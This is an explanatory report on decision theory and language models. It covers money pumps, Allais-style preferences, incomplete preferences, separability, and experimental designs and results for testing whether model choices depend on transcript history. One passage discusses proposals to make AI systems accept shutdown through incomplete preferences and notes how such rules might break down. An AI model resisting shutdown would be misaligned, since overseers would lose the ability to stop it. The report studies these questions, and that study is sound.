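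Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of regret over mistakes the agent could have foreseen, as opposed to bad luck. He illustrates this with a story Leonard Savage told to explain why he had changed his mind about his own Allais preferences. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would raise the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling until he reflects that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car.

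Hammond's proof would persuade neither McClennen nor Machina, since it assumes that only the remaining part of the tree matters. They could also avoid its conclusion by using its other main assumption, that the description of the consequences must include anything that ought to affect the decision, such as regret and sunk costs. If an agent cares about having abandoned a plan, then $3,000 after abandoning a plan and $3,000 without having abandoned one are different consequences. The two trees then offer different results, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Including more of the past in the consequences makes the axiom constrain the agent's choices less.

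### Incomplete preferences and the options an agent has turned down

So far, the agent has always either preferred one option to another or regarded the two as equally good. Hammond's theorem doesn't establish that every rational agent has such complete preferences, as a comment under Grilo's post points out. The rule must mark at least one option as acceptable at each node, and when it marks two, the theorem treats them as equally good. An agent that couldn't compare the two and picked one arbitrarily would behave in the same way, so the theorem shows only that a rational agent behaves as if its preferences were complete.

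Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, and would still have none if A paid only $2,990. Philosophers say that such an agent has incomplete preferences. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would instead prefer B if A paid $10 less.

Incomplete preferences could also explain the choices at the start of this section. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) notes that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained Allais's pattern this way in 1986 without giving up independence. Someone who can't compare A with B, or C with D, may happen to choose A and then D without preferring A to B or D to C. Two observed choices are therefore not enough to show that the pump would work, because the agent would also have to be willing to pay.

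An agent with incomplete preferences can also be money-pumped. Suppose it holds A, which is $3,000. It swaps A for B because it has no preference against doing so. For the same reason, it then swaps B for A minus $10. It ends with $2,990 when it could have kept $3,000.

This matters in practice because some proposals for AI systems that will let people shut them down rely on incomplete preferences (*On Money-Pump Arguments*). In 2023, Elliott Thornley, who has worked on such proposals, suggested that an agent should not choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has swapped A for B has turned down $3,000, so it refuses $2,990 and keeps B. Sami Petersen developed a formal version that compares whole plans from the start of the tree, and argued that an agent following it is safe from money pumps.

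These rules violate separability because they depend on the past, but they require less of the agent than resolute choice does. McClennen's agent has to keep B even though it prefers A. An agent with incomplete preferences has no preference between B and $2,990, so it can refuse the last swap without going against its preferences.

Gustafsson discusses a similar rule, under which an agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it. He accepts that this rule would block his money pump for completeness if rationality required agents to follow it, but he doesn't see why it would. The only thing wrong with taking $2,990 was that $3,000 was available, and after the first swap it no longer is. This seems right, but it shows only that departing from the plan may be permissible, not that keeping to it is a mistake. An agent with incomplete preferences can lose money this way,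 but it can also avoid the loss without ever choosing something it likes less.

Thornley's simple version also breaks down when everything still available is worse than something the agent once refused. A person who turned down $3,000 last year and can now have either $2,000 or $1,000 would have to refuse both. Comparing plans within a single decision problem avoids this, but then someone has to decide where the problem begins, as with Machina's procedure. The rule works only if the agent has a record of what it turned down. A language model that restarts in a fresh context, without a transcript of the earlier steps, might take the $2,990.

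Another worry is that the agent's preferences become complete in effect as it makes choices. Once it has swapped A for B and refused $2,990, it treats that offer exactly as if it preferred B. After enough such choices, it may be hard to distinguish from an agent that drew a complete set of preferences at random at the start and followed it. That would be a serious drawback for anyone who wants the agent to remain without a preference, as in the shutdown proposals.

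### When the past keeps a plan and when it breaks one

The agent that lost $20 in the first pump ignored its past. After the 25 per cent event, it chose A over B just as it would have with no history, and so abandoned the plan it had paid $10 for. McClennen's agent and Machina's agent carried out the plan that looked best at the start because they let the past affect their choice. So a model that makes the same choice whatever is in its transcript may still lose money to a trader, and one that changes its choice may be avoiding that loss.

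Loss chasing is different. Suppose an agent that will receive B tomorrow pays $10 to receive A instead, because it prefers A. Overnight it loses $1,000 on something unrelated. B's $4,000 prize now looks like a way to recover, so the agent pays another $10 to go back to B. It has the gamble it began with and has paid $20. The loss made it abandon its plan to take A, which it would still choose if someone offered it the same options without the loss.

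Even here, the switch to B isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that owed $3,500 might have planned from the start to take A if all went well and B if it lost the $1,000, since A would then no longer cover the debt. The choice after the loss looks the same whether the agent is following such a plan or making a mistake. An observer can tell which only by finding out what the agent would have chosen beforehand for the case in which it lost.

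## The transcript as the state from which a model decides

Finding out what an agent would have chosen beforehand is easier when the agent is a language model. An experimenter can copy the transcript at any step, change one line and ask the question again as often as needed, and no answer affects the next. But the experimenter first has to decide which transcripts should lead to the same choice.

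The model's policy, π(a | h), is the probability that it takes action a when its transcript is h. The policy stays the same as long as the model's weights and temperature do. Apart from small rounding differences between computers, a model that receives h today and again tomorrow has the same chance of betting both times. It may still bet today and decline tomorrow, because each action is sampled at random from these probabilities.

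If the whole transcript is treated as the state, a model always follows one fixed rule and can't be inconsistent. Its choices count as history-dependent only when someone compares two transcripts, h and h′, and claims that the difference between them shouldn't matter.

Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that drawing a token is equivalent to adding a random amount to each option's score and picking the option with the highest total. The temperature sets the size of the random amounts. Economists have used the same model, called a random utility model, since the 1970s to describe people's choices, with utilities in place of scores.

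The proof works for any scores, even those of a model whose internal numbers were random. Scores behave like preferences only if they stay stable when the prompt changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Buchanan and Foster tested this by having models choose between investments. The models ranked the investments consistently and nearly always rejected one that was worse in every respect. But moving an option within the list could change its score, and adding a third investment that nobody should want could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. These results count as failures only because Buchanan and Foster had decided that the order of a list is irrelevant.

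### Which transcripts should get the same answer

The simplest rule, which treats two transcripts as equivalent if they offer the same payoffs from here on, is too broad because the agent's choice can also depend on how much money it already has. Suppose a coin flip wins $60 or loses $30, and the agent's utility is again the square root of its money. With $100, betting has an expected utility of 10.51 and declining has 10, so the agent bets. With only $30, betting has an expected utility of 4.74 and declining has 5.48, so it declines. The agent breaks the rule even though its utility function is the same in both cases.

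A second rule also requires the same wealth. Suppose the agent has $100 and thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to win only 30 per cent of the time. Its chance of winning is 40 per cent, the flip is worth 10.08, and it bets. In another transcript, it first watches someone else flip the coin five times and win once. It now has good reason to decline, and does, because the coin is probably the bad one, which lowers its chance of winning to 36 per cent and the value of the flip to 9.91.

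The third rule adds that both transcripts must give the same information about what will happen next. If only final sums of money matter, expected utility then requires the same choice after both transcripts. This requirement is called separability, and the money-pump argument relies on it. Machina's agent breaks even this rule, because its choices depend on risks it has already survived.

It is hard to be sure that two transcripts give a language model the same information. If a transcript is full of risky bets that the user never objected to, the user probably tolerates risk. If the model has failed at a task four times, it may be bad at that task.

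In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten rounds of several two-player games. When the players could not communicate, Qwen 2.5 7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, switched actions between rounds 94.4 per cent of the time. A model that ignored the past and chose an action with a fixed probability p would switch 2p(1 − p) of the time, which is never more than half, so Qwen was clearly responding to its transcript.

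Switching can be a sensible response to what the other player did. But one of the games, Harmony, has an action that is better whatever the other player does, and both players do best when both choose it. In 591 of 600 pairs of Qwen players, both switched in every round of Harmony. It's hard to think of anything in the earlier rounds that would make this a good policy.

### Why any behaviour can fit expected utility

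Expected utility theory has a similar problem, because it doesn't settle how finely to describe outcomes. If an outcome is a whole history, any behaviour maximises some utility function, because an agent could always have one that ranks whatever it did above every alternative, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, citing Rohin Shah. An agent that pays for three swaps and ends up with what it started with may prefer that history to any other.

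More modest redescriptions can also remove an apparent violation of the independence axiom. In the money pump's four gambles, suppose that $4,000 has a utility of 100, $3,000 a utility of 78 and nothing a utility of 0. The agent then prefers B to A, by 80 to 78, and D to C, by 20 to 19.5, which satisfies the axiom. Now suppose that getting nothing after refusing a certain $3,000 has a utility of −15, while getting nothing otherwise still has a utility of 0. B is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 15 = 77, so the agent prefers A to B but still prefers D to C. These preferences seemed to violate the axiom, but they maximise expected utility when the two ways of getting nothing count as different outcomes.

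The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses the same redescription of outcomes for Allais's gambles and warns that it could excuse any violation of expected utility theory. It would also excuse loss chasing. If $100 after a loss is a different outcome from $100 without one, a model that bets only after losses has an unusual preference but makes no mistake.

The philosopher John Broome illustrates the problem with a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice may think that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. If that makes it a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative is Rome, his preferences are not cyclical. But if people may always distinguish outcomes in this way, the requirement not to have cyclical preferences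 rules nothing out.

Decision theory can't settle which splits are legitimate. According to *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017), the standard theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the agent. Any restriction on splits must therefore come from elsewhere. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two responses.

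The first is that some descriptions are better than others. One test is how simply a description accounts for the agent's choices. A utility function that lists every transcript separately is as long as the behaviour it describes and predicts nothing about the next transcript, while one equal to the square root of money is short and predicts choices that nobody has observed. Broome's test is whether it is rational to prefer one of the two outcomes to the other. For Maurice, this depends on whether avoiding cowardice is a good reason to go up a mountain, so applying the test requires judging what people should care about.

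The other response is to accept that the theory rules nothing out, and use it to measure what an agent believes and wants. Buchanan and Foster's estimates can be read this way. All the models they tested avoided risk, but to different degrees, so the choice of model affects a customer's investments.

When a model acts for someone else, I think the most useful restriction is to count only what that person cares about. A client whose account holds $100 has no reason to want a bet only because the account held $130 this morning. Some past losses may still matter to the client, for example if selling at a loss reduces a tax bill, and the description of the outcomes should then include the tax. A choice that depends on parts of the past that don't matter to the client is a mistake by the client's standard, even if some utility function would justify it.

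### Three measurements of one choice

Consider the choice in the money pump after the 25 per cent event has occurred, between A ($3,000 for certain) and B (an 80 per cent chance of $4,000). An experimenter can ask a model about it in three ways:

1. The plan. The transcript describes the whole tree, and the model commits itself to A or B before learning whether the event will occur.
2. The reached node. The transcript contains the earlier steps, including the event, and the model chooses now.
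3. The fresh choice. A new transcript offers A and B and contains nothing else.

When an experimenter asks a model for its plan, the wording of the question matters. In Homer's story, Ulysses would most like to sail past the sirens untied and go home, but he knows that he would stay with them if he tried. He would describe sailing past if asked for the best course he could imagine, and staying if asked what he would actually do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an agent that relies on the first answer naive and one that relies on the second sophisticated. The experimenter can avoid mixing up a wish and a prediction by telling the model that software will carry out whatever it picks.

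Each pair of measurements tests a different principle:

- Plan against reached node tests dynamic consistency.
- Reached node against fresh choice tests separability.
- Plan against fresh choice tests the independence axiom, because committing to A or B before the event amounts to choosing between C and D. This assumes that the model treats a two-stage gamble like the equivalent single gamble.

If a model's plan matches the choice it makes on reaching the node, and that choice matches the one it makes when it faces the same decision fresh, then the plan must match the fresh choice too. A model can therefore satisfy all three principles, one of them or none, but not exactly two.

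| Pattern | Dynamic consistency | Separability | Independence | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three match | Holds | Holds | Holds | The past makes no difference to this choice |
| Plan and reached node match | Holds | Fails | Fails | The model keeps to its plan, like McClennen's agent, or counts past risks, like Machina's |
| Reached node and fresh choice match | Fails | Holds | Fails | The model drops its plan, so a trader may be able to pump it |
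| Plan and fresh choice match | Fails | Fails | Holds | Something in the history moved the choice, as in loss chasing |
| None match | Fails | Fails | Fails | The history matters, and the order of the three rates shows in which direction |

A model may also depart from a plan because its preferences have changed. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) point out in *Preference Change* that decision theory assumed fixed preferences for most of its history. A model's preferences can change within a run only through the transcript. If the user writes "be careful from now on" halfway through, the model ought to drop a risky plan.

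Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden's 1998 experiment on people included all three measurements, and the results fitted the third row of the table. Planning for this report turned up no published test that makes all three comparisons on language models. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, come close to the second comparison. For the same state of a task, they had a model choose an action once from the full transcript and once from only its recent part. They did not ask the model for a plan, and the shorter transcript still contained some history.

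### A worked example

In an invented example, a model chooses B in 70 of 100 plans, at 40 of 100 reached nodes and in 20 of 100 fresh choices, all sampled independently.

Because the model draws its answers at random, two sets of 100 samples would differ somewhat even if the underlying probabilities were the same. If p and q are the two observed rates and each comes from n samples, the standard error of the difference is √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n). An approximate 95 per cent interval is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

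| Comparison | Difference (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plan minus reached node | 30 | 17 to 43 |
| Reached node minus fresh choice | 20 | 8 to 32 |
| Plan minus fresh choice | 50 | 38 to 62 |

None of the intervals includes zero, so the model violates all three principles. With three comparisons, a chance difference is more likely, but widening the intervals to allow for this only changes the middle one to between 5 and 35.

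With 20 samples of each, the middle interval would run from −8 to 48, and the experiment could not show whether the history mattered. Detecting a shift from 30 to 40 per cent four times out of five takes about 350 samples of each. Small samples can also lead to an impossible conclusion. If the rates were 50, 40 and 30 per cent with 100 samples each, only the largest difference would be statistically significant, and a careless reader might conclude that the model violates only independence, even though the largest difference is the sum of the other two.

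The rate at which a model's plan and its later choice disagree is a poor measure of history dependence, because random sampling also causes disagreement. A model that chose B with a probability of 50 per cent everywhere would disagree with its plan half the time, even if history had no effect on its choices. Here, a plan and an independently drawn choice at the reached node would disagree 54 per cent of the time. Lorè and colleagues give a formula that splits this rate into (p − q)², due to the change in probability, and p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), due to random sampling. The first part is 9 percentage points and the second is 45.

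The formula helps explain why messages between players made models' actions more stable. With the recorded history held fixed, the other player's latest message reduced Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 points. Of these, 8.7 came from the model becoming more certain of each action and 4.2 from its probabilities changing less between rounds.

In the invented example, the model's rate of choosing B at the reached node lies between its rates when planning and when choosing afresh. The model may follow its plan in some runs and ignore it in others, or the history may make B a little more attractive in every run, whatever the model planned. To find out which, the experimenter can ask for a plan and then continue the same transcript to the node. If the model follows its plan in 40 per cent of runs and otherwise chooses as it would afresh, about 36 of the 70 runs that planned B will choose it, and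 about 4 of the 30 that planned A will choose B. If the plan makes no difference, the numbers will be about 28 and 12. The total is 40 in both cases, so the experimenter cannot distinguish the two explanations from the overall rate.

Temperature can change which row of the table a model seems to fit. Suppose the model gave its answers as single tokens at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the same scores would produce B in 84, 31 and 6 per cent of cases. Near zero, the model would always plan B and would almost never choose it at the reached node or afresh. It would seem to satisfy separability, although its history still affects its scores. For open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public, researchers can avoid this problem by reading the scores directly, as Buchanan and Foster did. Reading the scores works less well when a model writes out its reasoning before answering,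 because the answer's probability then depends on the reasoning it writes.

Choices from the same run are not independent. If an experimenter collects 100 choices from 10 runs of 10 steps each, and the correlation between choices in the same run is 0.5, the 100 choices carry about as much information as 18 independent ones. To account for this, Lorè and colleagues estimated their margins of error by resampling whole pairs of players, with all their rounds.

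### What has to stay the same

If a model chooses differently at a node it has reached than when it is given the same options as a fresh choice, the two transcripts must be otherwise equivalent for the difference to show that the past matters. At least five other things can differ between them by accident.

If the model has a balance of $70 after a loss, the fresh transcript must also give it $70. Some prompts never mention a balance, and the model may then act as if it has a different amount when the transcript includes a loss.

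**Length.** Reaching a node usually makes the transcript longer, and length alone can change what a model does. Wan and colleagues found that, across eight tasks, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 when it kept its whole history and 64.9 when it kept only the last six rounds. In a maze, it scored 39 with the whole history and 74 with the last six rounds. They attribute this to the model copying its own earlier responses. As transcripts grew, the model paid more attention to those responses and about the same attention to the user's inputs, which is consistent with copying but doesn't prove it. However, GPT-4o-mini did better at simulated household tasks with its full history. A neutral history of the same length is a better comparison than no history, and some of the experiments on failing projects use one.

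The description of A and B should be the same word for word, with the options in the same order, because even irrelevant text can have an effect. Qwen's expected switching fell by 7.4 points when Lorè and colleagues added a meaningless passage to its prompt, and rose by 8.2 when they presented the same passage as a message from the other player. It helps to repeat the experiment with several wordings, since 100 samples of one prompt show only how the model responds to that prompt.

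**Information in past outcomes.** A model that has lost money on a bet may reasonably think the same kind of bet is worse than it looks. To reduce this effect, the experimenter can state the odds and make the earlier loss come from something unrelated, such as a parking fine. The experimenter can also ask the model to estimate its chance of winning in each transcript, as Arkes and Blumer asked participants about the plane in their stories.

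The same message can affect a model's choices differently depending on who is named as its author. A message that Qwen had written reduced Qwen's expected switching by 4.7 points when the prompt attributed it to Qwen, and by 13.1 points when the prompt attributed it to the other player.

If a prefilled history matches, token for token, one that the model produced itself, the model assigns the same probabilities to what comes next. Prefilled histories cause problems because they usually aren't exact copies. They may leave out reasoning that the model would have written, or include choices that it would almost never make, so the results may be poor evidence of how it behaves in use.

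Using only the model's own histories creates a different problem. If the node comes after a risky bet, only runs in which the model took the bet reach it, and their transcripts may contain the model's arguments for taking risks. A fresh transcript would lack those arguments, so any difference in the model's choices might come from them rather than from the bet's outcome.

An experimenter can combine the two approaches by recording real runs and replaying them with one thing changed, such as whether the bet won or lost. Lorè and colleagues used recorded games in this way to test the effect of messages. A replay measures one choice at a time, so it doesn't show how that choice, once added to the history, would affect the next one.

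## Tests of preference axioms with separate questions

In most tests of whether language models have coherent preferences, an experimenter asks the model many short questions, each in a separate transcript with no record of earlier choices, and then checks the answers for inconsistencies. A model that takes $100 today over $105 tomorrow may just be impatient, but if it takes the $105 when the order of the options is swapped, it has contradicted itself.

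The usual standard is a set of four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it were maximising expected utility:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or regards them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
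- Independence: the mixing condition that the common ratio effect violates.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested each axiom with its own questions, mostly on small open-weight models, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. For completeness, the researchers asked each question twice with the options reversed and required the same answer. For transitivity, they took three options and asked about every pair. In one set, the model had to choose the morally better option from each pair of a lie that saves a life, a silence that lets someone die, and a truth that leads to a death. For continuity, they offered a sure $20 against a gamble on $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five. The model should switch to the gamble once and not switch back. For independence, they checked whether a choice between two gambles stayed the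 same when both were mixed with a third.

The completeness score mostly measures sensitivity to the order of the options. A model that always names the first option fails, although it has no difficulty choosing. An agent with incomplete preferences in the philosophers' sense could pass by applying a fixed arbitrary rule to every pair it cannot rank.

### Reasoning and the instruction to maximise money

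Tak and colleagues found that models satisfied the axioms more often when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, which developers call thinking. This held across model families and sizes. They chart the score for each axiom and describe the gain in words. They conclude that using non-thinking models in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded", because such models often fail even basic requirements.

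However, the continuity and independence questions told the model to maximise its monetary gain. Tak and colleagues did this because they needed to know in advance how the model would rank the outcomes. This goal gives every question a correct answer. On average, the continuity gamble pays $10 plus $20 times the chance of winning, so the model should take it whenever that chance is above 50 per cent. A high score shows that the model followed the instruction and did the arithmetic, and thinking helps with both. It is weak evidence of how the model would choose if it had not been given a goal.

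The published example of an independence question is even easier. It offers a 67 per cent chance of $30 or a 67 per cent chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money would choose the $30 option, including people who show the common ratio effect. To detect that effect, a question has to offer a choice between a safer option and a more valuable one, so that the answer depends on how much weight the model gives to risk.

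Tak and colleagues asked some questions like this without setting a goal, though not to test independence. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose between a sure sum and a gamble. With thinking on, it switched sharply to the gamble when the gamble became worth more on average. Non-thinking models often barely responded to the difference in average value. An agent that always maximises expected value satisfies independence, so thinking models might well pass a fairer test, at least for small gains with stated odds.

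Other answers were less coherent. For household items, such as a mug it had just been given, Qwen3-4B with thinking enabled had an average minimum selling price of $5.17 and an average maximum buying price of $7.89. At those prices, someone could sell it a mug and buy it back at a profit of $2.72. People usually err the other way, asking more to sell an item than they would pay to buy it.

Answers can also be hard to interpret. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between receiving $20 and $30, it reasoned at length that an AI can't receive money and that it should therefore answer "Indifferent", but it then chose the $30.

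### Noisy answers and incoherent preferences

Tak and colleagues always took the model's highest-scoring token. This makes a near tie look the same as a strong preference, as does a temperature near zero. An experimenter who samples answers at random but asks each question only once can mistake chance variation for incoherence.

Suppose a model chooses X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z, each 60 per cent of the time. These rates fit the ranking X, Y, Z, but if the experimenter asks each question once, the three answers form a cycle 24 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6). Suppose a second model chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, each 90 per cent of the time. No ranking fits these rates, and its answers form a cycle 73 per cent of the time. Asking each question 100 times helps distinguish noise from a cyclic preference, because the first model's majority answers will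 usually give the ranking X, Y, Z, while the second model's will still form a cycle.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) used repetition in this way to test ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. It took five sets of five gambles from experiments on people. Each model chose between every pair of gambles within a set, presented in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices across the ten models.

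They tested two versions of transitivity that allow for noise. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a language model chooses X over Y at least half the time and Y over Z at least half the time, it also chooses X over Z at least half the time. Under the mixture model, the language model draws a complete ranking at random before each answer and follows it. With five gambles, choice probabilities fit the mixture model exactly when P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) is at most 1 for every choice of three gambles X, Y and Z. In the example, this quantity is 0.6 for the noisy model and 1.7 for the cyclic one.

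The two conditions can give different results. If a model follows the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY a third of the time each, it chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X two-thirds of the time each. Its majority choices form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity, even though every answer follows a transitive ranking. Something like this could happen if a model sometimes attends to the odds and sometimes to the prize.

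Only 11 of 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and 10 of those concerned the mixture model. All 11 came from versions Meta had trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions, not from the base models, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct alone. Six of the 11 came from questions that gave the odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize, so the result for the same gambles could depend on how Song and colleagues wrote the question.

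Song and colleagues combined the answers from both orders, so a model that always answered "Gamble 1" would appear to choose each gamble exactly half the time, which satisfies both conditions. The results therefore show that these models seldom have cyclic preferences, but not that they have preferences about the gambles at all. Such answering may partly explain why the base models never failed. The models are also several generations old, and they had to answer in a single token without reasoning.

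Repeating a question isn't enough to establish a preference, because a model that names the first option every time gives stable answers without preferring either gamble. Tak and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B Instruct was largely following the order in which two urns appeared, although it had at first seemed indifferent to whether the odds of drawing a winning ball were known.

### Reading preferences from token scores

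Reading an open-weight model's scores directly also avoids the need for repeated sampling. If the score for A exceeds the score for B by 0.1, the model chooses A 52.5 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. Reliably distinguishing this from a coin flip would take about 3,100 samples, but reading the scores takes one run.

Buchanan and Foster did this for the open-weight models among the twelve non-thinking models they tested, and sampled repeated choices from the proprietary ones. Each question offered investments with a stated average return and standard deviation, which measures how much returns vary. They valued an investment at μ − βR, where μ is the average return, R is the standard deviation squared plus μ squared, and β is the model's aversion to risk. In one example, A returns 5 per cent on average with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and B returns 12 per cent with a standard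 deviation of 20 per cent. A model should choose B if its β is below about 1.67 and A if it is higher. If the formula fits, β predicts a model's choices across many sets of investments.

Buchanan and Foster scored six properties. Scores were lowest for the two irrelevant changes described earlier, moving an option and adding a third investment that nobody should want. To test the first, they gave the same investment two labels, A and B, so the model should have given each label half the probability. A split of 60 to 40 scores 0.8 out of 1. Economists call insensitivity to the second change the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is different from the independence axiom, which Buchanan and Foster did not test.

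These failures had more effect on how strongly models preferred an investment than on which one they preferred. If being listed first adds 0.5 to an option's score, it reverses the choice only when the other option would otherwise have led by less than 0.5. So a model can rank a wide range of investments consistently and still choose unreliably between two that are close. Many of the classic questions about past losses use options that are close in value.

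### Tests that cover every implication of an axiom

Each of these studies checks only some patterns, so a model might pass and still be incoherent in a way that wasn't tested. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes tests that avoid this problem. They are based on theorems showing that a set of choices passes if and only if some utility function, set of probabilities, or both could have produced it. The paper contains proofs and a survey of earlier evidence but no new experiments.

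One test checks whether a model's shopping choices are consistent. Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a model with $10 buys two apples and four pears. Then the prices swap, and it buys four apples and two pears. Each time it could have bought the other basket for $8, so its choices imply that it strictly prefers each basket to the other. No utility function that values more fruit fits both choices. The economist Sydney Afriat's index measures how bad the contradiction is by shrinking the budgets until it disappears. In this example, that happens when the budgets fall to 80 per cent, so the index is 0.8. A consistent shopper scores 1. Andrews reports that GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in a 2023 study, higher than people in comparable experiments, though the study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets.

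A parallel test for probabilities checks whether someone could combine bets so that the model loses whatever happens. For example, a model that gives rain a 60 per cent chance and no rain a 50 per cent chance should accept $1.10 as a fair price for two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. It would then lose 10 cents either way. Andrews found no published study that had tested a language model's beliefs and preferences together in this way.

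A perfect score would show only that some objective fits the choices, and that objective could be terrible. Noise is also a problem for the shopping test, because a model that buys slightly different baskets each time may fail it without having a stable incoherent preference. Experimenters would need to repeat the questions here too.

### Preferences that change with instructions

A model's preferences may be coherent under each of two prompts but differ between them. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B, in thinking mode, to act as though it felt fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. Inducing emotions in this way lowered its axiom scores only modestly, so testing the axioms alone would have missed most of the change in its choices.

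In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten open-weight models decide how much of a pot of money to offer another player. The models knew they would keep everything if the other player refused, so a selfish player would offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, while Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing. The size of the pot made so little difference that Cook and colleagues regard the preferences as consistent. They also fitted a statistical model that separates random variation from a dislike of unequal shares, and attributed most of the behaviour to the dislike of unequal shares.

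The offers depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1 per cent when it advised the player, but offered about 44 per cent when the prompt asked it to be the player. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified offering 40 per cent by saying that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. That is a good reason in a better-known game where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here the player loses nothing if the offer is refused. Some of the apparent generosity may therefore come from confusing the two games.

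Cook and colleagues reliably made models more selfish by describing the division as a currency exchange or by adding a fixed pattern to the models' internal activations. Telling a model to adopt an invented person's personality had less effect.

They then tried a task with steps over time, in which a job-seeker receives wage offers and must accept one or keep looking. A more patient job-seeker holds out for a higher wage, so the choices show how much the model values later income. The models' answers fitted a stable preference less consistently than in the division game, and the models were harder to steer. The sequence of steps may not be the cause, because job search also requires a harder calculation. Still, an instruction that works on single questions may not work in a longer task.

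### What separate questions leave out

These tests are clean because every question starts afresh, so no choice can influence another. Song and colleagues deliberately designed their trials this way, and suggest testing choices across a history in future work. One result in Andrews guarantees that Afriat's index catches every contradiction, but it assumes that each choice depends only on the current prices and budget. That assumption is in doubt for an agent whose earlier choices stay in its transcript.

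A model can therefore pass a test of independence and still chase losses. Failing the test also doesn't show whether a model will keep to its plans when a trader makes a series of offers.

A test for cycles has the same limitation. Suppose a model chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X in separate questions, reliably and in every wording. To profit from this, a trader has to offer the swaps one after another. By the third offer, the transcript shows that the model has already paid twice and that it started with the option now being offered. None of these tests measures how the model responds to that third offer.

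## Scenarios that describe a past investment

The simplest way to test how a past investment affects a model's choices is to describe one in a short story, or vignette. The experimenter writes that someone has already put money into a project and asks the model whether to continue. A second version changes one detail of the past, such as the amount spent or who spent it, and the experimenter compares the answers over many runs. The method is cheap. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) spent less than $800 putting 30,000 pairs of short scenarios to each of twenty models.

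A difference in a model's choices between two versions of a scenario shows a sunk-cost effect only if the future looks the same in both. Suppose a firm owns a half-built machine and can finish it for $2 million. The finished machine has a 60 per cent chance of earning $3 million and otherwise earns nothing. Finishing brings in $1.8 million on average, so a firm that cares only about average returns should stop. In one version, the firm has already spent $8 million on the machine, and in the other, it got the machine free from a competitor that closed down. The firm has the same cash left in both. If a model finishes the machine more often in the first version, it is responding to the $8 million. The published scenarios specify less than this example does.

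### One investor deciding twice

Barkett and colleagues adapted Staw's experiment in four designs, with 6,500 trials in total, all using o4-mini. The first design, with 2,000 trials, stays close to Staw's experiment. The table shows how much of the second investment of $20 million went to the division that had received the first.

| Who made the first investment | Results since then | Average given to the same division |
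|---|---|---|
| The model | Bad | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Bad | $5.18 million |
| The model | Good | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Good | $14.19 million |

After bad results, the model gave the division $0.53 million less when it had chosen the division itself, the reverse of what Staw found in people. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95 per cent interval about $0.41 million to $0.65 million), but it is less than 3 per cent of the budget. After good results, whether the model had chosen the division itself made no significant difference.

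Something other than responsibility may explain the gap. The responsible model read a warning that its job depended on sound judgment, which gave it a reason to be seen dropping a failure. The other model read that management had hired it out of dissatisfaction with the previous research leadership, which gave it a different reason to do the same. The responsible model also picked the first division itself, while a random draw picked the predecessor's. If the model nearly always preferred one division, the experiment partly compares two divisions. Giving the predecessor the same choices that the responsible model had made would avoid this.

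Past results affected the allocation much more than responsibility did. The model gave the original division over $9 million more when that division had done well than when it had done badly. Barkett and colleagues describe this as rational divestment. The instructions were to allocate by expected contribution to future earnings, and five years of results are evidence of that contribution. Because the two transcripts contain different information, separability allows a different choice after each.

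$4.65 million wasn't necessarily the right amount, because the scenario leaves out what an extra million would earn in either division. A struggling division might gain more from research than one that is already doing well, so the allocations alone can't show whether the model or Staw's students made a mistake. Only the comparison between investors who saw the same results can show an effect of responsibility. That effect is small in the model and was undetectable in people in the Polish replication.

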